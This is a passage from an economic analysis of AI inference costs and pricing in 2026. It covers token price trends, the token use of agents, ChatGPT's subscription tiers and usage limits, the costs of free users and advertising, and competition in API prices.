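The hardware figure is slightly uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that hardware costs fall 30% a year, while *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a 1.3-fold improvement, which would raise the algorithmic part on GPQA Diamond from 3.2 to 3.5. This difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the algorithmic estimate, which could be anywhere from 1.5 to 6.8.

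"Better algorithms" here means everything except hardware and margins: smaller models trained to imitate larger ones, better training data, mixture-of-experts designs and better serving software. The estimate in the margin row is the weakest. If OpenAI and Google improved their models faster than the makers of open-weight models did, some of the apparent fall in margins comes from better technology. Epoch AI looked for shrinking margins in its 2025 study and found no clear evidence of them.

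### The price that buyers pay

Few customers search every month for the cheapest model that will do the job. Two studies from late 2026 cover more of the market, and both find prices falling much more slowly.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 list prices for 3,208 models and estimated how the price of a given level of ability changed across all models on sale. That price fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026 (95% interval roughly 10% to 59%). The price of models already on sale fell by only 7% a year, and the average list price rose. Half of the total decline came in February and September 2025, when developers released cheap new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano. Zhu found no decline in the first seven months of 2026.

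Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to models from many companies. Token prices, adjusted for the models' ability and features such as speed, fell by 71% a year between February 2024 and October 2026. The average price buyers paid fell by only 17% a year because they kept moving to better models. On a logarithmic scale, buyers took about 15% of the improvement as lower prices and 85% as better models.

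| Study | What it follows | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Cheapest token price for a given score | 9- to 900-fold |
| Roodman | Cheapest way to reach a given score | 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a test at a given score | 5- to 12-fold |
| Zhang and colleagues | OpenRouter prices, adjusted for ability | 3.4-fold |
| Zhu | All list prices, adjusted for ability | 1.7-fold |

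The rows also cover different periods, so method does not explain every gap in the table. But the first three rows show what a buyer could save by always switching to the cheapest adequate model, while the last two are closer to how prices changed in general. The slower rates are more relevant to a company's revenue.

The price trend in 2026 is less clear. Like Zhu, the FinOps Foundation, an industry body, reports that list prices are falling more slowly, mainly among cheap models. Roodman's estimate accounts for both the price per token and the number of tokens each model needs, and one very cheap new model is enough to lower it. Zhu also tried to calculate the price per completed task and could not establish that it had fallen, but that calculation covered only 14 of the 87 models behind Epoch AI's result, so it is weak evidence against that result.

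### Tokens per task

Newer models can need fewer tokens for the same work. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on a set of university-level maths problems. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 got the same score with 5 million, according to an Epoch AI comparison summarised in gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026).

As models improve, though, people usually give them harder tasks, which take more steps. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that the number of tokens AI systems generate per task grew about 100,000-fold over seven years, as the software tasks they could do went from a few seconds of human work to a few hours. Some of that growth comes from doing more work per task, so it doesn't show that an hour's worth of work has become more expensive.

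Agents account for much of the recent growth. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), the Stanford study, found that coding agents use 1,200 times as many tokens as a chat of several rounds and 3,500 times as many as a single reasoning problem. Token use also varies a lot between runs of the same agent on the same problem, so customers can't easily predict the bill. The FinOps Foundation gives a much lower ratio for reasoning and agent work together, 5 to 30 times as many tokens as a chat. The two estimates may not conflict, since a reasoning answer is usually far shorter than a session in which an agent repairs a program. Because of caching, costs rise by less than token counts.

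Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running whichever model had the best score on their benchmarks rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, while the cost of reaching any given score fell. They explain this with a hypothetical example in which inference becomes ten times cheaper but scoring one percentage point higher takes a hundred times as much of it, so the record score costs ten times as much as before.

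Ord and Epoch AI disagree about whether this burden will last. Ord argues that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, improves models mainly by teaching them to make good use of longer answers. Training is a one-off expense, but users pay for longer answers every time. Epoch AI replies in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that the cost of reaching any given ability falls fast and that the data on reinforcement learning are limited. For a customer with a fixed job, such as sorting emails, Epoch AI is probably right, and the extra cost will soon disappear. But a customer who always wants the best model will face the extra cost again with each release.

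Many customers want the best model. Fortune (2026) reports an analysis by the consultancy Bain, which found that token costs halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while token use grew by 450%. With 5.5 times the tokens at half the price, the total bill is 2.75 times as large. The analysts say companies don't keep the savings because they feel they have to upgrade.

Customers can often stay with a cheaper model, but doing so has drawbacks. GPT-5.6 Luna cost a fifth as much per token as GPT-5.5, the flagship OpenAI had released eleven weeks earlier. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) lists 23 benchmarks with results for both. Luna scored higher on 7 of the 10 that test agents and professional work, but lower on 14 of the 23 overall. It was also only about half as good at recalling details from long documents, so a firm that works with long contracts might reasonably pay five times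 as much for GPT-5.5.

### The number of tasks and the total bill

Data on the number of tasks are scarce because companies publish token or user counts instead. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled and estimates that up to nearly 2 billion agents could soon be running if they all used cheap models. Agents can start tasks without waiting for a person, so the number of tasks no longer depends only on how many people use AI and how often.

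Token counts depend on both the number of tasks and their length. Weekly use on OpenRouter, a young marketplace, grew from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026. Some of that growth may have come from winning customers from other sellers, but Zhang and colleagues found that Google's token count grew at least as fast. In their data, OpenRouter's revenue grew about twelvefold over a typical year, even though prices fell.

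The supply of chips limits this growth. Jason Li of Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, partly because newer chips have faster memory and connections. Spending on computing, including training, has grown about 4-fold a year at Anthropic and 3-fold at OpenAI, the two largest independent companies. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

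### Whether falling costs bring profits

People who expect AI companies to become profitable often argue that inference gets several times cheaper every year, so an assistant that loses money today will make money soon. This leaves out the price. A seller's margin on each token is

margin = 1 − (cost per token / price per token)

so it improves only if the price falls more slowly than the cost. Suppose the model maker in the contract example charged $10 per million tokens in the first year and spent $5 on computing, a margin of 50% and a profit of 5 cents per review. In the second year its cost falls tenfold, to $0.50. The result depends on what competition does to the price:

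| New price per million tokens | Fall in price | Margin | Profit per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | 5-fold | 75% | $0.30 |
| $1.00 | 10-fold | 50% | $0.10 |
| $0.50 | 20-fold | 0% | $0 |

If a seller has a 50% margin and its price and cost per token both fall tenfold, the margin stays at 50% but the profit per token also falls tenfold. If each review then uses twenty times as many tokens, the profit per review doubles. Growing token use multiplies the seller's profit or loss on each token.

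The estimates by Gundlach and colleagues suggest how much competition could reduce margins. A seller might start with a 60% margin, with costs that fall as fast as open-weight prices and prices that fall as fast as those of the cheapest models at a given ability. After one year, its margin would be 54% at the GPQA Diamond rates but almost nothing at the AIME rates. A company that sold only last year's abilities could therefore become much more efficient and still lose its profits.

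The leading companies do better than that as long as they have something that others can't match. List prices for existing models hardly change, as Zhu found, so when engineers make a model cheaper to run, the seller keeps the savings. This advantage doesn't last long, since on OpenRouter a leading model loses half its share of revenue within about twelve weeks. Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open-weight models are less of a threat than they seem, because the leading companies' models are also getting cheaper at every level of ability. But open-weight models are getting cheaper too, and in November 2025 they accounted for much of the low-cost and mid-cost parts of the market that Gundlach and colleagues studied. The leading companies' clear advantage was in the highest scores, which are also the most expensive to produce.

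The Information reported that OpenAI's gross margin fell from 40% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, short of the company's 46% forecast, because its server costs grew faster than its revenue. Anthropic expected its gross margin to rise from −94% to 40% over the same period, 10 points below its earlier goal. Both companies were selling into a market where a given ability was getting several times cheaper each year, so cheaper inference can't by itself explain why one margin fell while the other was expected to rise.

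Under flat monthly fees, growing token use can cancel out the savings from cheaper tokens. Suppose the same model maker also sells a $20 monthly subscription, and a subscriber asks for 100 reviews a month. In the first year, those reviews cost the company $5 a month. In the second year, tokens are ten times cheaper to produce, but each review uses 20 times as many, so the reviews cost $10. If the subscriber triples its use to 300 reviews, as the law firm did, they cost $30, and the company loses $10 a month on a customer who used to earn it $15.

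## Subscriptions, free users and advertising

An AI company can afford some subscribers who use $30 of computing a month on a $20 plan, as long as enough others use very little. Suppose 100 people subscribe at $20, with these invented costs:

| | Subscribers | Monthly cost of each | Total cost | Total paid | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light users | 70 | $2 | $140 | $1,400 | $1,260 |
| Regular users | 25 | $10 | $250 | $500 | $250 |
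| Heavy users | 5 | $82 | $410 | $100 | −$310 |
| All | 100 | $8 on average | $800 | $2,000 | $1,200 |

The five heavy users account for half of the computing, and the company loses $62 a month on each of them. It still makes $12 per subscriber on average because most subscribers use the plan very little.

If the few heavy users double their use and nobody else changes, the profit falls by a third. The company also can't choose who subscribes, and light users are the most likely to cancel because they get the least for their $20. If 20 light users left, the company would lose $400 of revenue and save only $40 in computing costs, so its profit would fall by 30%. Economists call this problem adverse selection, and insurers face it when healthy customers drop out.

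Agents make the gap between light and heavy users much wider, because an agent can work all night while a person can type only a limited number of questions in a day. At the earlier estimate of $8.50 for an hour of agent work on GPT-6.2 Astra, a $20 subscription covers about 2 hours and 20 minutes a month.

### ChatGPT's plans in late 2026

ChatGPT has the most detailed public record of prices and limits. The table below lists its individual plans. The last column divides each price by $8.50 to show how much agent work on OpenAI's best model a subscriber could do before that work costs more than the fee.

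| Plan | Monthly price | What it offers | Hours of Astra agent work the price covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Text chat on a small model, with ads | 0 |
| Go | $8 | More use than the free plan | 0.9 |
| Plus | $20 | Agents for office work and coding, with limits | 2.4 |
| Pro 100 | $100 | Higher limits | 12 |
| Pro 200 | $200 | Higher limits than Pro 100 | 24 |
| Pro 500 | $500 | The highest limits and a faster version of Astra | 59 |

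ChatGPT Plus has cost $20 a month since February 2023 and still has more subscribers than any other OpenAI plan, according to 张 (2026), in *OpenAI的高增长，踩刹车了*, an analysis on the Chinese business site Huxiu.

In January 2025, a month after OpenAI launched its $200-a-month plan, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was losing money on it because "people use it much more than we expected" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says he’s losing money on OpenAI’s $200-per-month subscriptions*). Altman had chosen the price himself and thought it would make some money, according to TelecomTalk's *OpenAI Is Losing Money on ChatGPT Pro Plan, Says CEO*. This is an example of adverse selection, since almost nobody pays $200 a month for an assistant without intending to use it a lot.

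Tokens have become much cheaper since then, but subscribers now run agents, which use far more of them. OpenAI has not published whether the plan makes money today, but its actions in autumn 2026 suggest that it still worries about the cost of heavy users. On 29 September it launched the $500 plan and announced that a month later it would halve the agent work included in Pro 200 without lowering the price (Constantin (2026), in *‘A new renaissance of creativity’: OpenAI’s DevDay adds a $500 plan*). OpenAI's stated reason was that its models had become more efficient, so subscribers needed a smaller allowance (*About ChatGPT Pro tiers*). Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse*, thought OpenAI was pushing its heaviest users towards the $500 plan.

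After subscribers complained, OpenAI doubled the limits on all three Pro plans on 29 October and told Pro 200 subscribers that their usage would stay the same (McNeal, 2026, *OpenAI caves to backlash and reverses course on reducing ChatGPT usage limits*). Both statements can be true if the doubling applied to the halved allowance, which would put existing Pro 200 subscribers back where they started. Either way, OpenAI found it hard to cut limits that customers were used to, even when the price stayed the same.

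### Limits, cheaper models and extra charges

A usage cap is the simplest protection against heavy users, but it works only if it limits something that tracks cost. Until December 2026, ChatGPT capped ordinary conversations by number of messages. On the earlier estimates for Astra, a short chat answer costs OpenAI 1.7 cents and a long reasoning answer 9 cents. A cap of 1,000 messages a month would therefore limit the cost to $17 for a user who gets only short answers, but to $90 for one who gets only long reasoning answers.

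OpenAI now limits subscribers' use by counting tokens. According to its *Understanding ChatGPT and Codex usage limits*, subscribers on the Plus, Pro and Business plans have a single allowance for ChatGPT and Codex, the company's coding agent. Harder tasks and better models use it up faster. Keverenge (2026) points out in *ChatGPT and Codex will share usage limits for paid users* that a subscriber could previously use up the Codex allowance building an app, then keep working on the problem with ChatGPT's reasoning models. Instant chat, the quick mode for everyday questions, doesn't count towards the allowance. Subscribers who run out can wait, move to a more expensive plan or buy credits.

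Under this system, a subscription is close to a prepaid bundle of tokens, with a limit on what any one person can cost. Light users still subsidize heavy ones, because people who use a tenth of their allowance pay the same as people who use all of it. OpenAI has not revealed the size of the allowances, so outsiders can't work out the maximum cost of a Plus subscriber.

ChatGPT also limits how much subscribers can use in any five hours. A weekly limit restricts a subscriber's total cost, while a five-hour limit spreads the work out, so OpenAI needs fewer chips for the busiest times. According to Gangwar (2026), in *Bad news*, OpenAI dropped the five-hour limit on agent work after it released GPT-5.6 in summer 2026, but restored it for Plus subscribers on 25 August to manage computing capacity. Pro subscribers remained exempt.

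Subscribers can reach these limits quickly. TechRadar's *‘I’m already down 25% in seven minutes!’* describes a subscriber to the $20 Plus plan whose single agent used a quarter of a five-hour allowance in seven minutes, a pace that would exhaust it in 28. OpenAI had just corrected what one of its executives called a "billing mistake" in how it counted GPT-6.2's usage, so subscribers could reach their limits up to 40% faster. One complaint on Reddit doesn't show what the typical subscriber experiences, and OpenAI expects that most people won't have to wait more often than before.

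OpenAI can also save money by answering with a cheaper model. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it added a router to ChatGPT that sent questions to a fast model unless they needed a slow reasoning model. For agent work, it sells GPT-6.1 Sol, which it advertises as nearly as capable as GPT-6 Astra at a fifth of the price. If OpenAI's costs differ in the same proportion, a $20 subscription covers about 12 hours of agent work on Sol, compared with 2.4 on Astra. On 10 August 2026, OpenAI removed the limit on free text chats and made GPT-5.6 Luna, an even cheaper model, the default for them, according to *ChatGPT付费用户5000万多吗* (数码速览, 2026), a post on the Chinese portal Sina. About two weeks earlier, it had cut Luna's price for developers by 80%.

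OpenAI has left one large gap in its limits. Dots, the always-on agents that it launched in September, have their own allowance, so using them doesn't reduce what a subscriber can do with ChatGPT or Codex. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced on 2 December that Plus subscribers would get them too. Light users make a flat price profitable, but a dot might watch apartment listings or look for a cheaper internet plan while its owner does something else. Someone who rarely opens ChatGPT could now cost as much as a regular user.

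### How much a free user can cost

Most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing, so the subscribers have to cover their computing as well. The company breaks even on answering questions when

paying share × (price − cost of a paying user) = free share × cost of a free user

Rearranging this gives the most that a free user can cost:

(price − cost of a paying user) × paying share / free share

Suppose 5% of users pay $20 a month and each of them costs $8 to serve, the average in the first table. Each subscriber then leaves $12 to support 19 free users, so a free user can cost at most $12 / 19, or about $0.63 a month. The $12 also has to cover payment fees, customer support, staff and research, so the real limit is lower.

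The limit changes a lot with both the paying share and the cost of a subscriber:

| Share of users who pay $20 | Subscriber costs $4 | Subscriber costs $8 | Subscriber costs $14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $0.49 | $0.37 | $0.19 |
| 5% | $0.84 | $0.63 | $0.32 |
| 8.3% (one in twelve) | $1.45 | $1.09 | $0.55 |
| 10% | $1.78 | $1.33 | $0.67 |

Increasing the paying share from 5% to 10% more than doubles what the company can spend on each free user, because each subscriber has fewer free users to support. If an app store keeps 30% of a $20 subscription, the company loses $6, which has the same effect as raising the subscriber's cost from $8 to $14. At a 5% paying share, this halves what the company can spend on each free user.

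### How many people pay, and how much they use

About one in twelve weekly ChatGPT users now pays. OpenAI told reporters on 2 December 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying subscribers and about 1.2 billion weekly users (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*). The number of subscribers seems to have doubled since February, when OpenAI announced more than 50 million subscribers and 900 million weekly users.

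Faisal warns that the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the February one left out business plans. According to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, ChatGPT also had more than 9 million paying business users in February. Including them brings the February total to 59 million, so the number of paying users grew by about 70%, and their share of all users rose from 6.6% to 8.3%. The 5% in the example is close to the consumer share in early 2026 (5.6%) but too low for the whole service today. A subscriber on the $8 plan supports far fewer free users than one on the $20 plan, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how many subscribers are on the $8 plan.

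Revenue per user can only be calculated from press figures. OpenAI had revenue of about $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and about 60% of it came from consumer subscriptions, according to Zhang Beibei's analysis on Huxiu. That is $3.4 billion, or about $23 a month for each of 50 million consumer subscribers, which is consistent with most subscribers being on Plus and a few on Pro. Total revenue was about $2.10 a month for each of the 900 million weekly users. By October, the figure was about $3.50, based on annualized revenue of $50 billion and 1.2 billion users. Part of the increase comes from developers and businesses that use OpenAI's models without opening ChatGPT. Zhang argues that revenue per consumer will be hard to raise while most subscribers stay on the $20 plan, so consumer revenue will grow mainly by adding subscribers.

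The best public data on how much people use ChatGPT are from 2025. The economist Aaron Chatterji and colleagues studied consumer conversations for *How People Use ChatGPT*, which OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* calls the largest study of its kind. In July 2025, about 700 million weekly users were sending 18 billion messages a week. That is 26 each, or about 110 a month. Multiplying by the earlier estimates for a short chat answer gives the monthly cost of an average user:

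| Model that answers | Cost of a short answer | Cost of 110 answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, at half its list price | 1.7 cents | $1.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, at half its list price | 0.43 cents | $0.47 |
| DeepSeek's models in early 2025 | 0.026 cents | $0.03 |

A company that answered free users with its best model would spend three times the $0.63 limit, while one that used a mid-priced model would stay under it. The choice of default model therefore matters much more for free users than any cap on messages, which helps explain why OpenAI lifted the cap while switching to Luna.

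The average includes subscribers, who probably send more messages than free users. Use has also grown since 2025. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that people use ChatGPT more often and for more kinds of tasks the longer they have had it. Images, voice and long reasoning answers cost more than the short text answers in the table.

A separate estimate starts from OpenAI's cost of revenue, which press reports put at about $3.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026. If free users accounted for 40 to 50% of that, as Sevilla and colleagues estimated they did for inference in 2025, they cost $1.4 to $1.75 billion, or 55 to 69 cents a month for each of about 840 million free users. That is close to the $0.63 limit, and the total would have taken 41 to 51% of consumer subscription revenue. The true cost is higher if OpenAI counts some free use as marketing, as Sevilla and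 colleagues suspect it did in 2025.

The 11 free users behind each subscriber today would cost $6 to $7.60 a month at 55 to 69 cents each. A $20 subscription would cover them and leave something over if the subscriber cost less than $12 a month to serve. An $8 subscription would leave only 40 cents to $2 for the subscriber's own use.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

Advertising raises the limit on what the company can spend on a free user by one cent for every cent of advertising revenue that user brings in. OpenAI introduced ads in February 2026, at first for adults in the United States on the free and Go plans, while people on Plus and more expensive plans saw none. OpenAI displays the ads separately from the answers and says the ads don't influence them.

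On 31 August, less than 200 days later, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put annualized ad revenue at $1 billion. That was about 2.5% of the company's total at the time, according to the Korean news report *챗GPT, 200일 만에 연간 환산 광고매출 10억달러 돌파* (정, 2026). OpenAI has not published a newer figure, but by 21 October its ads were running in 89 countries, up from about 40 at the end of August, and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them (OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*).

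August's advertising revenue, at a rate of a billion dollars a year, came to about 9 cents a month for each free user, or roughly 15% of the estimated 55 to 69 cents each one cost. At the same cost per person, about 1.1 billion free users would cost $7 to $9 billion a year, so advertising would have to grow to seven to nine times its August level to pay for the free plan by itself.

That is a lot of growth, but advertising in ChatGPT is less than a year old, and free users there reveal more about what they want than people scrolling through a social network. OpenAI tells advertisers that people come to ChatGPT with clear goals, such as choosing software or planning a renovation. Its own usage data support this to some extent. Work has fallen from 51.6% to 32.2% of consumer requests, and advice has overtaken writing as the most common use (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as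 writing loses its top spot*). Advertisers gain more from reaching someone who is asking which washing machine to buy than someone who is rewriting a work email.

It is less certain that this revenue will last or be profitable. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reports that a few days before OpenAI's August announcement, advertising agencies were complaining on LinkedIn that the ads weren't performing. Companies often set aside small budgets to try a new place to advertise, and they stop if it doesn't bring in sales. A run-rate figure from the first months doesn't separate those trials from lasting demand. A ChatGPT answer also costs far more to produce than a page of search results, so OpenAI has to earn more from each free user than a search engine does to make the same margin.

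### Future customers or a permanent cost

Free use can also pay for itself by turning people into subscribers, and the 2026 figures give this some support. Between February and December, ChatGPT gained about 300 million weekly users and 41 million subscribers. That is about 14 new subscribers for every 100 new users, twice the share of users who were paying in February. Many of the new subscribers were probably existing free users, which is what OpenAI hopes for.

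The cost of serving free users can then be treated as a marketing expense. OpenAI gained 41 million subscribers in nine months, or about 4.6 million a month, which is roughly 0.5% of its free users. If a free user costs 62 cents a month, the middle of the estimate above, OpenAI spends about $130 on free use for every subscriber it gains. A subscriber who brings in $12 a month after computing costs repays that in 11 months. One who pays $8 and costs $3 takes more than two years, and many people cancel before then. The calculation counts every new subscriber as a result of free use, including employees whose companies bought them a business plan.

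One argument is that most of the eleven in twelve users who don't pay never will. ChatGPT is four years old, so many of them have had years to subscribe and have decided that the free version is good enough. That version has been better since August, with unlimited text chat and a button for deeper reasoning. OpenAI could make the free plan worse to push people into paying, but users could move to free assistants from Google and Meta, which can fund them from their other businesses. New users are increasingly spread around the world, and those in poorer countries are less likely to afford $20 a month. Advertisers also usually pay less to reach them.

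Free users can be profitable even if they never pay, as they have been for search engines and social networks. For ChatGPT to do the same, advertising revenue per free user has to grow faster than the cost of answering them. The only public comparison so far, 9 cents of revenue against 55 to 69 cents of cost, is far from break-even.

The two strategies also conflict. A generous free plan keeps people on ChatGPT and gives advertisers a larger audience, but it removes the ordinary reasons to subscribe, leaving mostly agent work to sell. According to Constantin, over 35 million people a week were using OpenAI's agents for office work and coding in September, equal to at most about a third of the current number of subscribers. If future subscribers come mainly for the agents, they will cost much more to serve than the light users in the first table, and each will contribute less toward the cost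 of serving free users.

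## Usage-based prices for developers and businesses

A company that charges by the token has no trouble with heavy users, because a customer who uses ten times as much pays about ten times as much. The customer instead bears the uncertainty about next month's bill, and can usually respond to a large one by using less or buying from someone else.

### What developers pay for

Anthropic's *Pricing* lists these prices per million tokens in late 2026:

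| Model | Input | Storing input in a cache | Reading it from the cache | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $10 | $0.20 | $40 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $5 | $0.20 | $20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $2.50 | $0.10 | $10 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (prompts up to 100,000 tokens) | $0.10 | $0.125 | $0.01 | $0.50 |

A developer who expects to send the same text again can store it for five minutes at 25% above the normal input price, or for an hour at double that price. For each later request within that time, the developer pays a small fraction of the input price for the stored text, so five-minute storage saves money even if the text is reused only once.

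Developers also pay less if they can wait and more if they want speed. Anthropic and OpenAI both halve their prices for batches of requests that don't need an immediate answer. OpenAI's *Flagship models* also lists discounts of 30% for background work with a two-hour deadline and 40% with an eight-hour deadline. Customers who accept a delay help fill servers in quiet hours. Both companies' fast modes now cost double the standard price, and OpenAI's "Ultrafast" mode costs three times the standard price until the end of February 2027 and six times after that.

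Offering several models lets a seller charge different prices for different kinds of work. For short prompts, Fable 5.2 costs 80 times as much per token as Haiku 5.5. A customer can use Fable to plan a program and Haiku to write routine tests, so the seller gets some revenue from work that nobody would pay Fable's price for.

### The price of one coding session

Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Reading Is Not Free*, analysed ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code, from June to August 2026. The engineer held 42 sessions, each covering about 18 requests for help and 89 calls to the model on average. Dividing their token totals by 42 and applying Opus 5.5's prices gives the cost of an average session:

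| | Tokens | With caching | Without caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier text, read from the cache | 22,392,000 | $4.48 | $89.57 |
| New text, stored in the cache | 1,150,000 | $5.75 | $4.60 |
| Other input | 4,000 | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Output | 86,000 | $1.72 | $1.72 |
| Total | 23,632,000 | $11.97 | $95.91 |

Caching cuts the price by 88%, and only 14% of the remaining price is for text that the agent writes. The totals exclude the work of subagents, which are extra copies of the assistant that handle parts of a task. A few very long sessions probably raise the average.

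Cache prices can matter more than advertised prices. GPT-6.2 Astra has the same input and output prices as Fable 5.2, but its cached input costs twice as much, so the same session would cost $23.93 on Astra and $19.46 on Fable. Opus 5.5's advertised prices are 20% lower than Opus 5's, but the session costs 42% less because Anthropic also cut the price of reading from the cache by 60%.

The engineer's habits affect the bill too. Each call read about 70,000 tokens from the cache at the start of a session and 372,000 near the end. On Opus 5.5, reading 372,000 tokens costs 7 cents. If the engineer takes a break long enough for the five-minute cache to expire, storing those tokens again costs $1.86.

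Customers who try to save tokens can end up paying more. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) describes an experiment that removed 38% of the text an agent's tools returned. The bill rose 7% because the agent took extra steps to recover what was missing.

### What keeps prices above cost

In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) used two datasets to study this market. The first contains prices from July 2023 onward and token counts from January 2025 onward, both from OpenRouter. The second contains daily records of individual firms' model usage on Microsoft's Azure cloud between July 2023 and June 2025.

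Open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar benchmark scores, yet they never accounted for more than 30% of the tokens on OpenRouter. Weighted by use, the prices of closed models changed in 0.9% of weeks, compared with 10.5% for open-weight models. OpenRouter's customers are mostly young technology companies, which should be more willing than banks or hospitals to try an unfamiliar model, so the preference for closed models is probably at least as strong elsewhere.

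Part of the explanation is that benchmarks miss differences that customers care about. A better model can be worth a lot when it saves an employee's time. The average session costs $13.48 more on Fable 5.2 than on Sonnet 5.5. For a firm whose engineers cost $100 an hour, Fable is worth the extra cost if it saves about eight minutes per session. Demirer and colleagues found that programmers mostly chose models close to the best available, while people who wanted translation or role-play used much weaker ones.

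Trust also helps providers charge more. 张 attributes Anthropic's strength in finance and law partly to its promise that Claude Code doesn't touch customers' data. Both Anthropic and OpenAI charge 10% extra to process data in a particular region, which some customers need for legal reasons.

Large companies are also slow to change models because many need internal approval first. This is one reason about 20% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue still came from older models, according to 许's *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书*, an account of a discussion among SemiAnalysis analysts. Microsoft and Google make switching harder by selling models together with cloud services.

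A company whose servers are already full gains nothing from a lower price, because it can't serve the extra customers.

### What pulls prices down

Competition keeps the price of open-weight models close to the cost of running them. By December 2025, 14 open-weight models on OpenRouter each had at least ten sellers, while most closed models had one. The cheap models have also become easier to trust. Sacra notes that the American company Fireworks offers Moonshot's Kimi K3 on servers in the United States without keeping customers' data. Cursor, which makes a popular coding tool, built its own model on an earlier version of Kimi, so it has an alternative to buying from Anthropic.

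Routing software, which picks a model or seller for each request, makes price differences matter more. OpenRouter can send a request to the company offering a model at the lowest price, and a firm can reserve an expensive model for the steps that need it.

*How should AI be priced?*, a paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, examines how the maker of a better AI model should respond to a cheap open-weight rival. In the paper's economic model, customers who gain little from AI switch to the cheap product and those who gain most stay with the expensive one. The seller should therefore cut prices for the customers in between, who might leave or split their spending.

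### The price cuts of 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 in three versions: Sol, the most capable, Terra and Luna. It cut the prices of Terra and Luna three weeks later, on 30 July, though companies often wait months to cut prices (Axios, *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices*, 2026). On 21 August it also cut Sol's price as a temporary promotion (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol*, 2026).

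| Input / output price per million tokens | At launch | From 30 July | From 21 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 / $30 | $5 / $30 | $4 / $20 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.50 / $15 | $2 / $12 | $2 / $12 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1 / $6 | $0.20 / $1.20 | $0.20 / $1.20 |

OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) attributes the July price cuts to greater efficiency. Sol had helped rewrite the software that runs the models, which reduced serving costs by 20%, and its experiments made generating tokens over 15% more efficient. If the two gains are separate, together they reduce costs by about 30%, which would cover Terra's price cut but not Luna's. OpenAI mentions other improvements without giving figures. Unless those were very large, either Luna had a wide margin at launch or OpenAI gave up profit to compete with cheap Chinese models, which Axios described as a growing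 source of pressure.

By December, the three leading companies charged identical prices for several models that compete with each other:

| Input / output price per million tokens | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8 / $40 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | |
| $4 / $20 | | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
| $2 / $10 | GPT-6.2 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | |
| $0.10 / $0.50 | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Haiku 5.5 (short prompts) | |

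Anthropic came down to the top price in November by launching Fable 5.2 for 20% less than Fable 5.1 (Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*). Until the end of November, Google returned half of customers' spending on Gemini 4 Argon as credits, which made its effective price $2 and $10 (Google Cloud). Most of these cuts came with new models, so outsiders can't tell how far each was a response to a rival, but matching prices at every level suggest that the companies watch each other closely.

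Anthropic estimated that its price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to Sacra. With the same usage at the old prices, its revenue would have grown by 52% instead of 47%.

### How far demand responds to price

A price cut increases revenue only if customers buy enough extra tokens to make up for it. After Luna's 80% cut, OpenAI needed to sell five times as many Luna tokens to earn the same revenue.

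Economists measure how sales respond to price as a price elasticity, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If it is above one, a small price cut raises revenue. Elasticity is difficult to estimate because prices and demand affect each other. For example, a company might cut a model's price because customers are losing interest, which would make the cut look ineffective. Demirer and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing companies that sell the same model and tracking how each one's sales changed as its price changed from day to day. They estimated an elasticity just above one.

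In the short run, lower prices probably increase total demand less than they increase a single seller's sales, because some of the seller's new customers come from competitors offering the same model. The researchers therefore doubt that lower prices soon cause a large increase in the total use of AI. Their method also provides little information about closed models such as Luna, which few companies sell. Over several years demand could respond more, because developers build products that would have been too expensive before, but the study doesn't measure that.

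An elasticity just above one is good for revenue but can be bad for profit. Suppose a company sells 100 million tokens at $1 per million, and each million costs it 10 cents to produce. It cuts its price by 80%, and the elasticity is 1.1:

| | Tokens sold | Revenue | Cost | Profit |
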